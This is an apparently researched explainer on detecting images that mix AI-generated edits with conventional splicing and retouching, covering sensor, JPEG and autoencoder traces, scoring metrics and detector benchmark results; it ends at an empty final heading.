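# Detecting images that mix AI edits with conventional photo editing

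## What is a hybrid image?

A hybrid image contains at least one conventional edit and at least one AI edit. A conventional edit moves or retouches existing pixels, using Photoshop or a similar program. An AI edit adds new pixels produced by a generative model, usually a diffusion model, which is a neural network that builds a picture by removing noise in small steps. For example, an image is hybrid if someone pastes a man into a street photograph and then uses an AI tool to erase a road sign.

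Image forensics is the study of how to tell, often from the pixels alone, whether and how someone has changed a picture. Researchers have mostly studied AI edits and conventional edits in separate projects, although people who alter pictures have no reason to keep the two apart. Tahir and Bal (2024) point out in *Deep Image Composition Meets Image Forgery* that, in practice, a manipulator may use several methods at once.

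Papers call conventional editing "manual", "traditional", "classical" or "physical". "Physical" is misleading, because in these papers it means changing pixels with ordinary software, not rearranging real objects in front of the camera.

### Conventional edits

Splicing means pasting a region from one image into another. Tahir and Bal break the work into four steps. The forger chooses a position for the object, then cuts it out by giving each pixel a transparency value α between 0 and 1, a step called matting. Blending combines the two pictures pixel by pixel:

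new pixel = α × foreground + (1 − α) × background

If the foreground's weight, α, is 0.5 at the fuzzy edge of someone's hair, a foreground brightness of 200 and a background brightness of 100 blend to 150. The last step is harmonisation, which shifts the pasted object's colours towards those of its new surroundings. Putting another photograph behind a subject is also splicing, and *GIFTBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that locate forgeries, classes it that way.

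Neural networks can now do the matting and the harmonising. Tahir and Bal used a network for each step to build a set of 24,964 spliced images. Those images still count as conventional edits, because the networks only set the transparency and colour of pixels that a camera had recorded. If a relighting model repainted the pasted person from scratch, the result would be an AI edit.

Copy-move means copying a region and pasting it elsewhere in the same image. A forger can use it to make a crowd look larger or to hide something. *GIFTBench* includes cases where a patch of background covers an object. *THEMIS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can spot fraud in the figures of scientific papers, classifies an edit as copy-move rather than splicing whenever any part of the picture appears twice.

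Removal takes an object out and fills the hole. The edit is conventional if the fill is texture cloned from nearby, and an AI edit if a generative model produced it, even if a viewer could not tell the results apart. Retouching, such as blurring or adjusting contrast, changes how a region looks but not what it contains. Tahir and Bal consider retouching less dangerous than the other methods by itself, but dangerous when it hides them. These categories vary between papers. *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025), for example, groups small colour corrections with the insertion and removal of whole objects.

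### AI edits

In generative inpainting, a person marks a region of an image and a model fills it. A text prompt or reference picture may guide the fill; without one, the usual aim is to remove what was there. In instruction-based editing, the person types a request, such as replacing the dog with a cat, without marking a region, and the model determines where to make the change. In *FragFake*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write thousands of such requests for ordinary photographs, each to add or replace one object, and four editing models to carry them out.

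A forensic examiner also needs to know what happened to the rest of the picture. Some tools keep the original pixels everywhere outside the marked region, which produces a pasted-back edit. Others send the whole picture through the model and return a fully regenerated image, in which every pixel is new, including those the user wanted to keep. The two results may look the same. A picture that a model makes from a text prompt alone differs from both because it has no original. It is entirely synthetic and has not yet been edited.

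### Rounds

A round is one editing step that starts from the output of the step before. Some papers say turn or stage. Take an unaltered photograph of a street and put it through three rounds:

| Round | Step | Kind of edit | Pixels that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Splice in a man from another photograph | Conventional | The man and the blended edge around him |
| 2 | Remove a road sign by pasted-back inpainting | AI | The patch where the sign stood |
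| 3 | Send the whole image through an instruction-based editor, with the request to turn a blue car red | AI | All of them |

After round 1 the picture is an ordinary splice, and after round 2 it is a hybrid. In round 3 a viewer would notice only the red car, but the model has re-created the whole street scene, including the pasted man and the patch where the sign stood.

### Four questions for a detector

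The simplest question is whether anyone altered the image at all. Researchers call this detection, and the answer is one score for the whole picture. For the street photograph, the right answer is yes after every round. A correct yes can still mislead. In December 2026, a photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father contained an AI watermark, a hidden signal that some AI tools add to their output. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) traced the watermark to changes that protected the family's privacy, and AI had not generated the scene.

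Localisation is the task of finding where an image was altered. The detector produces a mask, a map that labels each pixel as edited or unedited. After round 2 the correct mask covers the man and the patch where the sign stood. After round 3 every pixel is new, and two masks are defensible. One covers the whole picture, which is literally correct but helps nobody. The other covers the man, the missing sign and the car, which are what a newspaper editor would want to see. Anyone who builds a test set has to choose between them. Two labels may also be too few. Nandi and Natarajan (2026), in *Can Image Splicing and Copy-Move Forgery Be Detected by the Same Model?*, label pixels as pristine, source or target. Their example is a forger who duplicates an act of violence in a picture of a peaceful protest. Marking only the pasted copy could mislead a viewer about the scene, so their model also marks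 the source, the region that was copied.

Attribution means identifying the kind of edit, or the tool, that produced each altered region. In the street photograph, the answer is splicing for the man, inpainting for the sign and an instruction-based edit for the car. Many tests don't accept a separate answer for each region. One prompt in *THEMIS* requires exactly one choice from a list that includes splicing, copy-move and AI-generated, where "AI-generated" covers pictures that AI made wholly or in part. After round 2, the street photograph fits two of the options.

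The remaining question is whether the order of the edits (man, then sign, then car) can be recovered. If the man and the sign do not overlap, swapping rounds 1 and 2 could produce practically the same picture, leaving little or no evidence in the pixels of which came first.

### How researchers score the answers

Localisation scores compare the detector's mask with the true one. Suppose an edit changed 100 pixels, the detector marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both masks. Precision, the share of marked pixels that really are edited, is 60/80 = 0.75. Recall, the share of edited pixels that the detector found, is 60/100 = 0.6. F1 combines them into one number:

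F1 = 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 0.67

IoU, short for intersection over union, divides the pixels in both masks by the pixels in either:

IoU = 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5

F1 and IoU are two ways to score the same prediction, so an F1 from one paper and an IoU from another can differ even when the detectors perform equally well. For a single image, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). By design, neither score gives credit for pixels that the detector correctly left unmarked. If an edit covers 1% of a photograph, an empty mask labels 99% of the pixels correctly, but its F1 and IoU are both 0.

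A high overlap between the predicted and actual edited regions does not always mean that a detector can recognize signs of forgery. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) describes a case where a forger replaces the whole background, so software not designed to detect forgery can locate the edit by outlining the subject.

Detectors usually output a number between 0 and 1, and an image counts as altered if its score is above a chosen cut-off. *ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a shared codebase for comparing detectors, uses 0.5 throughout. AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a detector gives a random altered image a higher score than a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 4 altered and 5 unaltered images there are 20 such pairs, and if the detector ranks 17 of them correctly,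 the AUROC is 0.85. A detector with a perfect AUROC can still fail at a particular cut-off. If it gives every altered image 0.4 and every unaltered one 0.2, its AUROC is 1, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it misses every altered image.

### Four separate fields

Du and colleagues divide research on fake images into four fields that have become increasingly separate. Deepfake detection covers faces, including face swaps and changed expressions, and its tools normally return one label per image. Image manipulation detection and localisation covers tampering in photographs of any subject, and its tools usually return a mask, often with a label as well. AI-generated image detection classifies whether a model made the entire picture, also with a single label. The fourth field covers altered text in documents such as receipts and certificates, and its tools return masks.

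The separation extends to the software. Du and colleagues describe a standard deepfake benchmark that depends on facial landmarks, the positions of features such as eyes and mouth, and a standard manipulation benchmark that requires masks from every dataset and model. Neither benchmark can easily use the other's material. They object that in practice nobody knows beforehand which type of fake they are looking at. The street photograph, for example, is a case for manipulation localisation after round 1, but after round 3 it also resembles the images used in AI-image detection.

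The separation between AI edits and conventional edits has weakened a little. The manipulation datasets that Du and colleagues use include two of AI-inpainted pictures, with 512 images from the GLIDE diffusion model and 3,621 from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, though these are kept apart from the older splicing collections. According to *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, well-known localisers have been trained mostly on splicing, copy-move and removal, and detectors aimed at local AI edits are more recent. Current systems also still handle the two kinds of edit separately. For example, *Media Intelligence Platform*, an October 2026 design for checking several kinds of media, has one module for AI-generated images and another for classical editing of real photographs.

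### Two altered news photographs

Sun and colleagues motivate their work on partly edited images with an example from July 2024. After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, the Associated Press photographer Evan Vucci photographed Secret Service agents surrounding Trump. A day later, a version in which the agents are smiling spread on social media, and many who shared it argued that the attack was staged. The agents are not smiling in the original, as Tuquero (2024) confirmed for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Image that appears to show Secret Service agents smiling*.

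The effects lasted for weeks. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) counted 5,340 posts on X with the words "Secret Service" and "smiling" in the month ending August 8, and one post about the smiles drew more than 260,000 views. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had attached a fact-check to the altered picture, and its systems sometimes wrongly applied it to the real one too.

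The original photograph shows that the forger changed the Secret Service agents' faces, but how is much less certain. Lead Stories' *Secret Service Agents Were NOT Smiling While Escorting Trump To Safety* (2024) reports that a detection tool found substantial evidence of generative AI. DFRLab, using the tool TrueMedia, reported strong evidence of manipulation but could not say whether it came from generative AI or ordinary photo editing. Check Your Fact's *No, Photos Do Not Show Donald Trump And Secret Service Agents Smiling* (2024) calls the picture photoshopped, a word many people use for any edit. The picture is therefore a documented partial edit of unknown kind, and these reports don't show that it is a hybrid.

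A picture from January 2026 comes closer. The US homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota. Armstrong's expression is blank, and the face of the agent beside her is blurred. About 30 minutes later the White House posted the same photograph, altered to show Armstrong in tears, according to LBC's *White House posts digitally altered picture of woman arrested after ICE protest*. The agent's face is still blurred in the White House version, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), so the picture was edited at least twice, first to add the blur and then to add the tears.

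Whether the picture is a hybrid depends on which tools made the edits. One clue about the tears is that Google's check for its own AI watermark, SynthID, at first indicated that Google's AI tools had altered the picture. A later run gave the opposite result, and The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that Google could not explain the discrepancy. The blur looks like plain retouching, but a privacy edit can carry an AI watermark, as in the Khanna photograph, and none of these reports names the program that made the blur.

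## What traces do conventional and AI edits leave?

Every photograph carries regular patterns from the camera that took it and from the file format that stored it. A conventional edit breaks those patterns in one region. An AI edit fills a region with pixels that never had them, and some AI tools also strip them from the rest of the picture. Most of the evidence for these traces comes from images with a single kind of edit, so applying it to images that mix the two is an inference.

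### What a camera leaves in an unedited photograph

*Pixel-Inconsistency Modeling for Image Manipulation Localization* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a camera usually produces an image. Light passes through the lens and then through a colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters over the sensor, so each pixel records only one colour. Software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, makes pixels partly predictable from their neighbours, in a pattern that repeats across the picture. Colour correction, noise reduction and compression follow.

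The sensor also adds noise. Some of it is random and changes with every shot. The rest is fixed and comes mainly from photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), in which manufacturing flaws make some pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) treats traces of image capture and compression as inevitable in an unmanipulated digital image. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and coarsens the fine detail in each one, which leaves a faint 8-pixel grid.

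### Broken sensor noise

An examiner can recover a camera's PRNU from many of its photographs. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, the examiner runs a denoising filter over each photograph, keeps what the filter removed, and combines these leftovers.

noise residual = photograph − denoised photograph

reference pattern = average residual over many photographs

Random noise and leftover scene detail largely cancel in the average, while the fixed pattern stays. The examiner then correlates the questioned image's residual with this reference pattern. The cut-off for a match balances wrongly accepting a camera against wrongly rejecting it. To localise an edit, the examiner can repeat the measurement in a small moving window. In the street photograph, the spliced man would appear as a patch with no correlation. This would happen even if the same camera took both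 pictures, unless the man was pasted onto exactly the pixels he had occupied before, because the pattern is tied to positions on the sensor.

The camera that took an image is often unavailable, so a detector has to compare regions of the image with each other. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) notes that noise tends to behave alike across almost all of a natural image, so a region with different noise can stand out. For example, a man photographed in dim light and pasted into a sunny street would look grainier than his surroundings. Newer detectors learn the comparison from data. *PUMA* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) describes two: Noiseprint, a neural network that suppresses the scene and extracts a camera fingerprint, and TruFor, which combines a learned noise fingerprint with the ordinary colour image.

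Demosaicing allows a similar check on a smaller scale. A detector measures how accurately neighbouring pixels predict each pixel and checks whether that accuracy rises and falls in step with the filter mosaic. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats every two pixels. Kong and colleagues cite a method that scores every 2 × 2 block in this way and turns the scores into a map of likely forgery. They note that most such methods require the mosaic type in advance and work poorly with the more complex processing in recent cameras.

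### Mismatched JPEG grids and double compression

A patch cut from a JPEG keeps its original block lines. If it lands at a random position, those lines have a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the surrounding grid, since there are 8 possible horizontal offsets and 8 vertical ones. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) builds test images in which only the grid changes, using a randomly chosen grid that has a 63/64 chance of differing from the original. A detector measures the small jumps in brightness at block edges to find the best-fitting alignment for each region.

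In a copy-move edit, the copied region's JPEG grid lines up with the surrounding grid if the forger shifts the region by a multiple of 8 pixels in both directions. Such a shift also preserves the two-pixel Bayer cycle. For example, moving a region 16 pixels right and 24 down preserves both patterns, but moving it 17 pixels right instead of 16 breaks both.

Detectors can also look for traces of double compression, which occurs when a JPEG is edited and saved as a JPEG again. JPEG converts each block into 64 numbers that describe its coarse and fine variation, and rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the camera's step for one of these numbers is 5 and the forger's final save uses a step of 3. The first save leaves only multiples of 5. Dividing 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 by 3 and rounding gives 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10, so a histogram of the final values has gaps at 1, 4,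 6 and 9, and the pattern repeats at higher values. In a real file the gaps are not quite empty, because the software rounds the pixels between the two saves. A region from elsewhere did not go through the first rounding on the same block grid, so its values fill the gaps. The detector compares histograms from different parts of the picture and marks the region without gaps.

Neither test works if the original was never a JPEG, and simpler compression checks can fail even when it was. One popular check, error level analysis, estimates the compression error in each block. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* reports a composite image in which this analysis found no irregularity.

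### Resampling after scaling or rotation

A pasted object rarely has the right size or angle, so the forger resizes or rotates it. The software must then calculate pixel values at positions where no pixel existed. For example, linear interpolation can enlarge a row of three pixels with brightness 10, 14 and 20 to 10, 12, 14, 17, 20. Every second value is now the exact average of its two neighbours, a regular pattern that real scenes don't produce.

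A detector predicts each pixel from its neighbors and records the error. In an enlarged region, the error drops at regular intervals, and a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into repeating waves, shows this pattern as sharp peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the scale and angle, so they give a rough estimate of how much the forger resized or rotated the region. Shrinking leaves weaker evidence because the software discards pixels and the remaining ones depend less on each other. JPEG compression adds its own pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, which can hide the peaks.

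### Seams and duplicated content

Pixels with different histories meet at the edge of an edited region. Kong and colleagues say pixel inconsistency is most prominent there, and they train their network to predict both the boundary and the region. MVSS-Net, another detector, combines evidence from boundaries and noise.

Forgers soften the edges of a spliced region to avoid a visible jump, but softening leaves a trace too. Halfway across the softened edge, each pixel is half foreground and half background. If both pictures have independent noise of the same strength, the noise variance there is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 times the original. The edge becomes a thin band that is less noisy than the picture on either side.

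The evidence of a copy-move edit is the repeated content. Comparing noise levels won't reveal it, since the copied pixels come from the same photograph under the same light. *Image Generation Models* describes a way to search for the repetition that Popescu and Farid developed in 2004. Their program cuts the image into small overlapping blocks, reduces each block to a few numbers by principal component analysis, and sorts the blocks by those numbers, which puts near-identical blocks next to each other. A detector then looks for many pairs with the same displacement, since a single pair may just be two bits of blank wall. The neural network BusterNet marks both the source and the copy.

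### How latent diffusion inpainting works

Most current inpainting tools use latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image called the latent. *Order within Chaos* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in three steps.

First, an encoder compresses the original picture into a smaller array of numbers called a latent. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 numbers per position. A 512 × 512 colour photograph goes from 786,432 values to 16,384, a 48-fold reduction. The tool shrinks the mask to match.

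Second, the model fills the masked part. It starts from random noise and denoises step by step. The model would also redraw the surroundings, so at every step the tool overwrites them with the original latent, to which it has added the amount of noise appropriate to that step:

latent = mask × generated latent + (1 − mask) × noised original latent

The mask is 1 where the edit goes and 0 elsewhere. Near the end of denoising, almost no noise is left, and the latent outside the mask is nearly the same as the original picture's.

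Third, a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. Encoder and decoder together form the autoencoder. The tool can now save the decoder's output as it stands, which gives a fully regenerated image:

output = decoder(edited latent), at every pixel

Or it can copy the original pixels back over everything outside the mask, which gives a pasted-back edit:

output = mask × generated + (1 − mask) × original

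Suppose a pixel outside the mask has a brightness of 118 in the original and the decoder returns 121. The fully regenerated image contains 121, but if only the edited region is pasted into the original, the pixel stays at 118. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a dataset with both types of output, shows that the differences outside the mask are subtle but visible on close inspection, for example in a man's teeth, sunglasses and beard.

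A pasted-back edit is in effect a splice from a generated picture. Its formula is the splicing formula from the first section, with the mask in place of α and the generated picture as the foreground. Adobe Firefly in Photoshop makes the edit even more like a splice. Mareen and colleagues found that it automatically adds a gradient border, so the mask takes values between 0 and 1 near the edge. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that many users get this kind of edit without asking for anything special, because Photoshop's Generative Fill and options in other common tools restore the background.

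### The autoencoder trace

The encoder has to discard some information, and it loses what is hardest to predict. Nebioglu and colleagues treat a photograph as scene plus sensor noise. An autoencoder trained mainly to minimize squared error returns something close to the average of all the pictures that fit the latent. Because the latent holds almost nothing about the noise, the noise averages out, and the output has less high-frequency energy, meaning less variation from pixel to pixel.

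They tested the explanation by running real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no diffusion step at all. They then measured how far the frequency content of the unmasked background moved from that of the original:

| Stage | Distance from the original background |
|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 17.9 |
| Diffusion added, with the latent outside the mask held fixed | 18.2 |
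| Complete inpainting | 18.4 |
| Complete inpainting with the original pixels pasted back | 0.0 |

The autoencoder alone accounts for 97.3% of the shift. It also changes pixels outside the edited region, where 43% of the total difference between an inpainted picture and its original lay. The error was larger in pictures with more fine detail (a correlation of 0.94), so a photograph of gravel should show the trace more strongly than a photograph of clear sky.

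Newer autoencoders leave a weaker trace. FLUX.1's stores 16 numbers per position, while Stable Diffusion's stores 4. On the researchers' measure of change in the background, FLUX.1 scored 1.63 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.41. RePaint, which diffuses the pixels directly and has no autoencoder, scored 0. The trace therefore depends on how a generator is built, and it may fade as designs change.

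### Smoother texture inside the mask

A generated region can also differ from a photographed one in its finest texture. Wang, Wu and colleagues make this the basis of FLAME, a detector for localising AI edits. Their argument starts with two neighbouring pixels in a real photograph. Each is the true colour plus random noise with variance σ² in each of three colour channels, and the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the other. On average, then:

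squared difference = (difference in the scene)² + 6σ²

The 6 comes from two pixels times three channels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, neighbouring pixels on a perfectly even wall differ by 24 on this measure. The autoencoder smooths away some of this variation. In their account, the diffusion model smooths away more, because neural networks learn coarse patterns before fine ones and training on squared error favours average-looking outputs.

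They therefore expect low variation inside the edit, higher variation outside it, and a thin spike at the boundary, where the tool joined two latents that do not quite match. To expose this pattern, they compute a map. For each pixel, they take the squared colour difference to each of its eight neighbours, divide it by a small constant, and apply tanh, which levels off at 1. The pixel's value in the map is the average of the eight results. With their constant, a difference of one brightness level in one channel gives about 0.74, and a difference of two gives almost exactly 1. Strong edges in the scene therefore count for little more than faint noise, as intended.

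The FLAME paper presents the pattern as a theorem, but the proof assumes its most important premise, that generated texture varies less than photographed texture. The paper's experiments are stronger evidence. Replacing the map with the plain colour image lowered FLAME's F1 from 0.662 to 0.380 on images from the two datasets that supplied its training data, so the map clearly contains useful information.

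This trace is not enough evidence on its own, because evenly coloured areas of real photographs also score low. FLAME needs a general-purpose segmentation model to rule them out. Compression and noise also make the trace harder to detect. Average F1 over seven test sets fell from 0.517 to 0.417 after ordinary JPEG compression at quality 75, and to 0.371 after the researchers added noise, which restores some of the missing variation everywhere. Detection also depends on the type of edit. On pictures edited with Qwen-Image-Edit, F1 was 0.463 when the model had replaced an object and 0.263 when it had removed one. A removal fills the gap with more of the surrounding grass or wall, and the researchers suggest that this texture differs less from the real background.

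### What survives inside and outside the mask

In a pasted-back edit, the pixels outside the mask are the originals, so they keep their PRNU, demosaicing pattern and JPEG history and lack the autoencoder trace. The generated pixels inside the mask never passed through a sensor or colour filter and have no earlier JPEG grid, but they carry the autoencoder trace and the smoother texture. If the original was a JPEG and the forger saves the result as a JPEG, only the background shows double compression. Because these traces all change at the edge of the mask, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026), in *DiffusionPrint*, regard splice-detection methods as still applicable to such images.

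In a fully regenerated image, the decoder has produced the pixels both inside and outside the mask. Nebioglu and colleagues measured PRNU directly and found that standard inpainting destroys the correlation with the camera's pattern, while pasting the original background back restores it exactly. Because the autoencoder trace covers the whole regenerated image, it is strong evidence that a model processed the picture, but it cannot be used to locate the edit.

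Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos compared the frequency content of real patches, real patches after the autoencoder, and generated patches to see how much the two sides still differ. They did this for Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL (its larger successor) and FLUX. In all three, the autoencoder made the frequency content of the real patches closer to that of the generated ones. FLAME's cue shrinks for the same reason. Suppose the autoencoder keeps 30% of the noise term in the earlier example, so that 24 becomes about 7. In a pasted-back edit, the detector compares 24 outside the mask with a value below 7 inside. In a fully regenerated image, it compares about 7 with a value below 7, so a much smaller difference remains.

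### Why instruction-based editors leave so little

Instruction-based editors usually work without a mask, so they don't paste an edited region back into the original image and leave no seam between the two. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptForge-350k*, a dataset of 354,258 pairs of original and edited images, call this kind of editing a global re-synthesis. They argue that it leaves JPEG artefacts, splicing boundaries, upsampling anomalies and sensor noise "significantly diminished or obliterated".

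Sensor noise and demosaicing patterns vanish because the encoder discards fine variation unrelated to the scene. JPEG evidence vanishes because the decoder writes new values everywhere, and the next save puts a single new grid over the whole picture. When the model redraws the scene, it also smooths over slight irregularities between neighbouring pixels, such as a seam or a resampled patch from an earlier splice. Some editors also shift the picture, so even if a little PRNU survived, it would no longer sit at the right positions for the usual correlation test. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana and FLUX.1 Kontext crop their input internally, and had to realign each pair of images before comparing them.

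They expect a subtle mismatch in texture and meaning to remain, since the editor copies the structure of the unedited parts from the original but invents the edited part. They assume this and did not measure the loss of each trace separately. Their detector's results support it indirectly. The detector reached an IoU of 0.625 on the four editors in its training data and averaged 0.415 on others, so something in these images does distinguish the edited region, although part of it is specific to each editor.

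FLAME shows the same pattern, with an F1 of 0.624 on a set of pasted-back DALL-E 2 edits and 0.295 on Nano Banana edits. Some of that difference comes from unfamiliarity with newer editors, because further training on a mix that included 500 images from another new editor raised the Nano Banana score to 0.454.

### Traces by type of edit

In the table, "present" means the trace can mark the edited region, "absent" means this type of edit does not normally create the trace, and "erased" means the edit removes this kind of trace from the whole picture. The JPEG rows assume that the original pictures were JPEGs.

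| Trace | Splicing | Copy-move | Pasted-back AI edit | Fully regenerated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in the PRNU pattern | Present | Present | Present | Erased |
| Break in the demosaicing pattern | Present, unless the patterns happen to align | Present, unless the shift preserves the pattern | Present | Erased |
| Shifted JPEG grid | Present in 63 of 64 alignments | Present, unless the shift is a multiple of 8 both ways | Absent: the patch has no earlier grid | Erased |
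| Region without the double compression seen around it | Present | Present, unless the grids align | Present | Erased |
| Resampling | Present if the forger scaled or turned the object | Present if the forger scaled or turned the copy | Absent, unless the tool resized the patch | Erased |
| Seam at the boundary | Present, weaker after blending | Present, weaker after blending | Present, weaker with a gradient border | Faint if the tool used a mask; otherwise erased |
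| Duplicated content | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Autoencoder trace | Absent | Absent | Present inside the mask only | Present everywhere, so it does not mark the region |
| Lower high-frequency variance in the edited region | Absent | Absent | Present | Present, with less contrast |

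## Why do detectors built for one kind of edit miss the other?

A localiser trained on splicing and copy-move looks for regions that differ from their surroundings, while an AI-image detector looks for signs that a model generated the picture. Each tool fails when the evidence it looks for is missing. A pasted-back edit gives the AI-image detector only a patch to work with, and a fully regenerated image gives the localiser little contrast. The experiments below test conventional edits and AI edits in separate images, and none uses images known to be hybrid, so any conclusions about hybrids are inferred.

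### One edit, saved in two ways

Mareen and colleagues designed TGIF2 to compare fully regenerated images directly with pasted-back ones. They used six models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX.1) to make 271,788 edited images from 3,124 photographs in MS-COCO, a public collection with outlines of the objects in each picture. In most edits, a model refilled the outline of an object, or a box around it, from a prompt that named the same type of object, for example replacing one cat with another. Where the tool allowed it, the researchers kept both versions. Firefly produces only pasted-back edits. SDXL discolours the whole picture, which makes a pasted patch obvious, so they kept only its regenerated output.

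They ran eight published localisers on the test images without retraining them. A pixel counted as edited if its score passed 0.5, and the table gives the average F1:

| Localiser | Pasted-back edits | Fully regenerated images |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| ImageForensicsOSN | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| MantraNet | 0.12 | 0.03 |
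| MVSS-Net++ | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SPAN | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the eight detectors can handle pasted-back edits, and all eight fail on regenerated images. The two columns cover slightly different sets of generative models, but the gap is just as wide within one model. On objects that Stable Diffusion 2 had replaced, CAT-Net fell from 0.89 on pasted-back edits to 0.04 on regenerated images. CAT-Net compares JPEG traces and TruFor compares noise. Both can find a pasted-back patch without any information about generative models, but full regeneration erases most of both kinds of trace.

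Mareen and colleagues then tested 17 AI-image detectors on the regenerated images only, because detectors of this type consistently miss pasted-back edits. Eleven scored an AUROC above 0.8 on edits by Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL or both. B-Free, which was trained on real photographs paired with AI reconstructions of the same scenes, scored 1.00 on both models when the edit covered an object. These detectors return one number per picture, so even one with a perfect score can't show an examiner where the edit is.

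FLUX.1 edits were harder for both kinds of tool. On images regenerated with FLUX.1, B-Free dropped to between 0.85 and 0.88 for edited objects. RINE, another detector trained on latent diffusion, fell from 0.97 on Stable Diffusion 2 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Only four of the eleven good detectors stayed above 0.8 on every FLUX.1 subset. On pasted-back edits, the localiser MMFusion fell from 0.73 on Stable Diffusion 2 to 0.59 on the "dev" version of FLUX.1. TruFor fell from 0.83 to 0.73, while CAT-Net fell only from 0.89 to 0.87.

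### Localisers that favour objects

In nearly every dataset of inpainted pictures, the edits replace objects, so a localiser can score well by outlining whatever looks like the main object. To check for this, Mareen and colleagues also made edits inside random rectangles, with an empty prompt. On FLUX.1 dev edits pasted back into the original picture, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.73 for objects to 0.58 for rectangles and MMFusion's fell from 0.59 to 0.45, while CAT-Net's rose from 0.87 to 0.92.

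The researchers suspect that TruFor and MMFusion rely partly on object boundaries. The rectangles differ from the objects in size and shape, which could change the scores by itself. But the rise in CAT-Net's score suggests that the rectangles were no harder to find from compression traces, so reliance on boundaries is the likelier explanation. On regenerated images, TruFor averaged 0.22 for objects and 0.08 for rectangles, so part of the little it found may have come from picking out objects that people were likely to change.

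### AI upscaling

An AI edit can remove evidence from a picture without changing its content. Mareen and colleagues doubled the size of each image with Real-ESRGAN, a popular program that enlarges pictures by generating plausible fine detail, and then shrank the result back to the original size. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary interpolation, which doesn't generate new detail.

Interpolation lowered CAT-Net's F1 on pasted-back edits from 0.87 to 0.76, and Real-ESRGAN lowered it to 0.06. TruFor's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.76 with interpolation and to 0.21 with Real-ESRGAN. The effect on AI-image detectors was uneven. On regenerated images, the AUROC of PatchCraft, the best of the 17 on average, fell from 0.95 to 0.53, while B-Free's fell from 0.92 to 0.86. One detector trained on pictures collected from the internet improved from 0.65 to 0.78.

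A splice that someone has upscaled in this way is a hybrid image. TGIF2 has no such splices, since its pasted patches come from generators, but CAT-Net and TruFor depend on the same kinds of trace for both kinds of image.

### Small edits

When an AI edit is pasted back into the original photo, only the patch contains generated pixels for a detector to find, so the patch's size matters. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much, using three detectors trained only on fully synthetic pictures and real photographs. It tested them on 337,272 inpainted images and 30,620 real ones from TGIF2, its predecessor TGIF, and BR-Gen, which also includes images with replaced skies, ground and whole backgrounds.

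The best of the three detectors, built on a general-purpose vision network called DINOv3, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on BR-Gen, 0.69 on TGIF and 0.52 on TGIF2. All three performed close to chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture. Scores improved substantially when it covered more than 20%, and at about 65% the DINOv3 detector did as well as it did on fully synthetic pictures.

In their comparison of generators, the DINOv3 detector scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on four older inpainting methods, but 0.43 on Firefly and between 0.41 and 0.45 on FLUX.1, which means it tended to rate real photographs as more synthetic than the Firefly and FLUX.1 edits. Pandolfini and colleagues attribute this largely to the newer models' better textures. However, the Firefly and FLUX.1 edits cover 5.5% of the picture on average, compared with 56.4% for the older methods, so the smaller size of the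 edits could also explain the lower scores.

The same problem affects the study's comparison of output types. The DINOv3 detector scored 0.71 on masked inpainting and 0.60 on full regeneration, the opposite of what TGIF2 would suggest. Yet on TGIF's regenerated images alone, it scored 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.92 for SDXL. The study's conclusion lists full regeneration among both the easy and the hard cases. The most likely explanation is that the pooled groups differ in generators and mask sizes, and that regeneration by itself does not make an image hard for these detectors.

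### Restoring the original background

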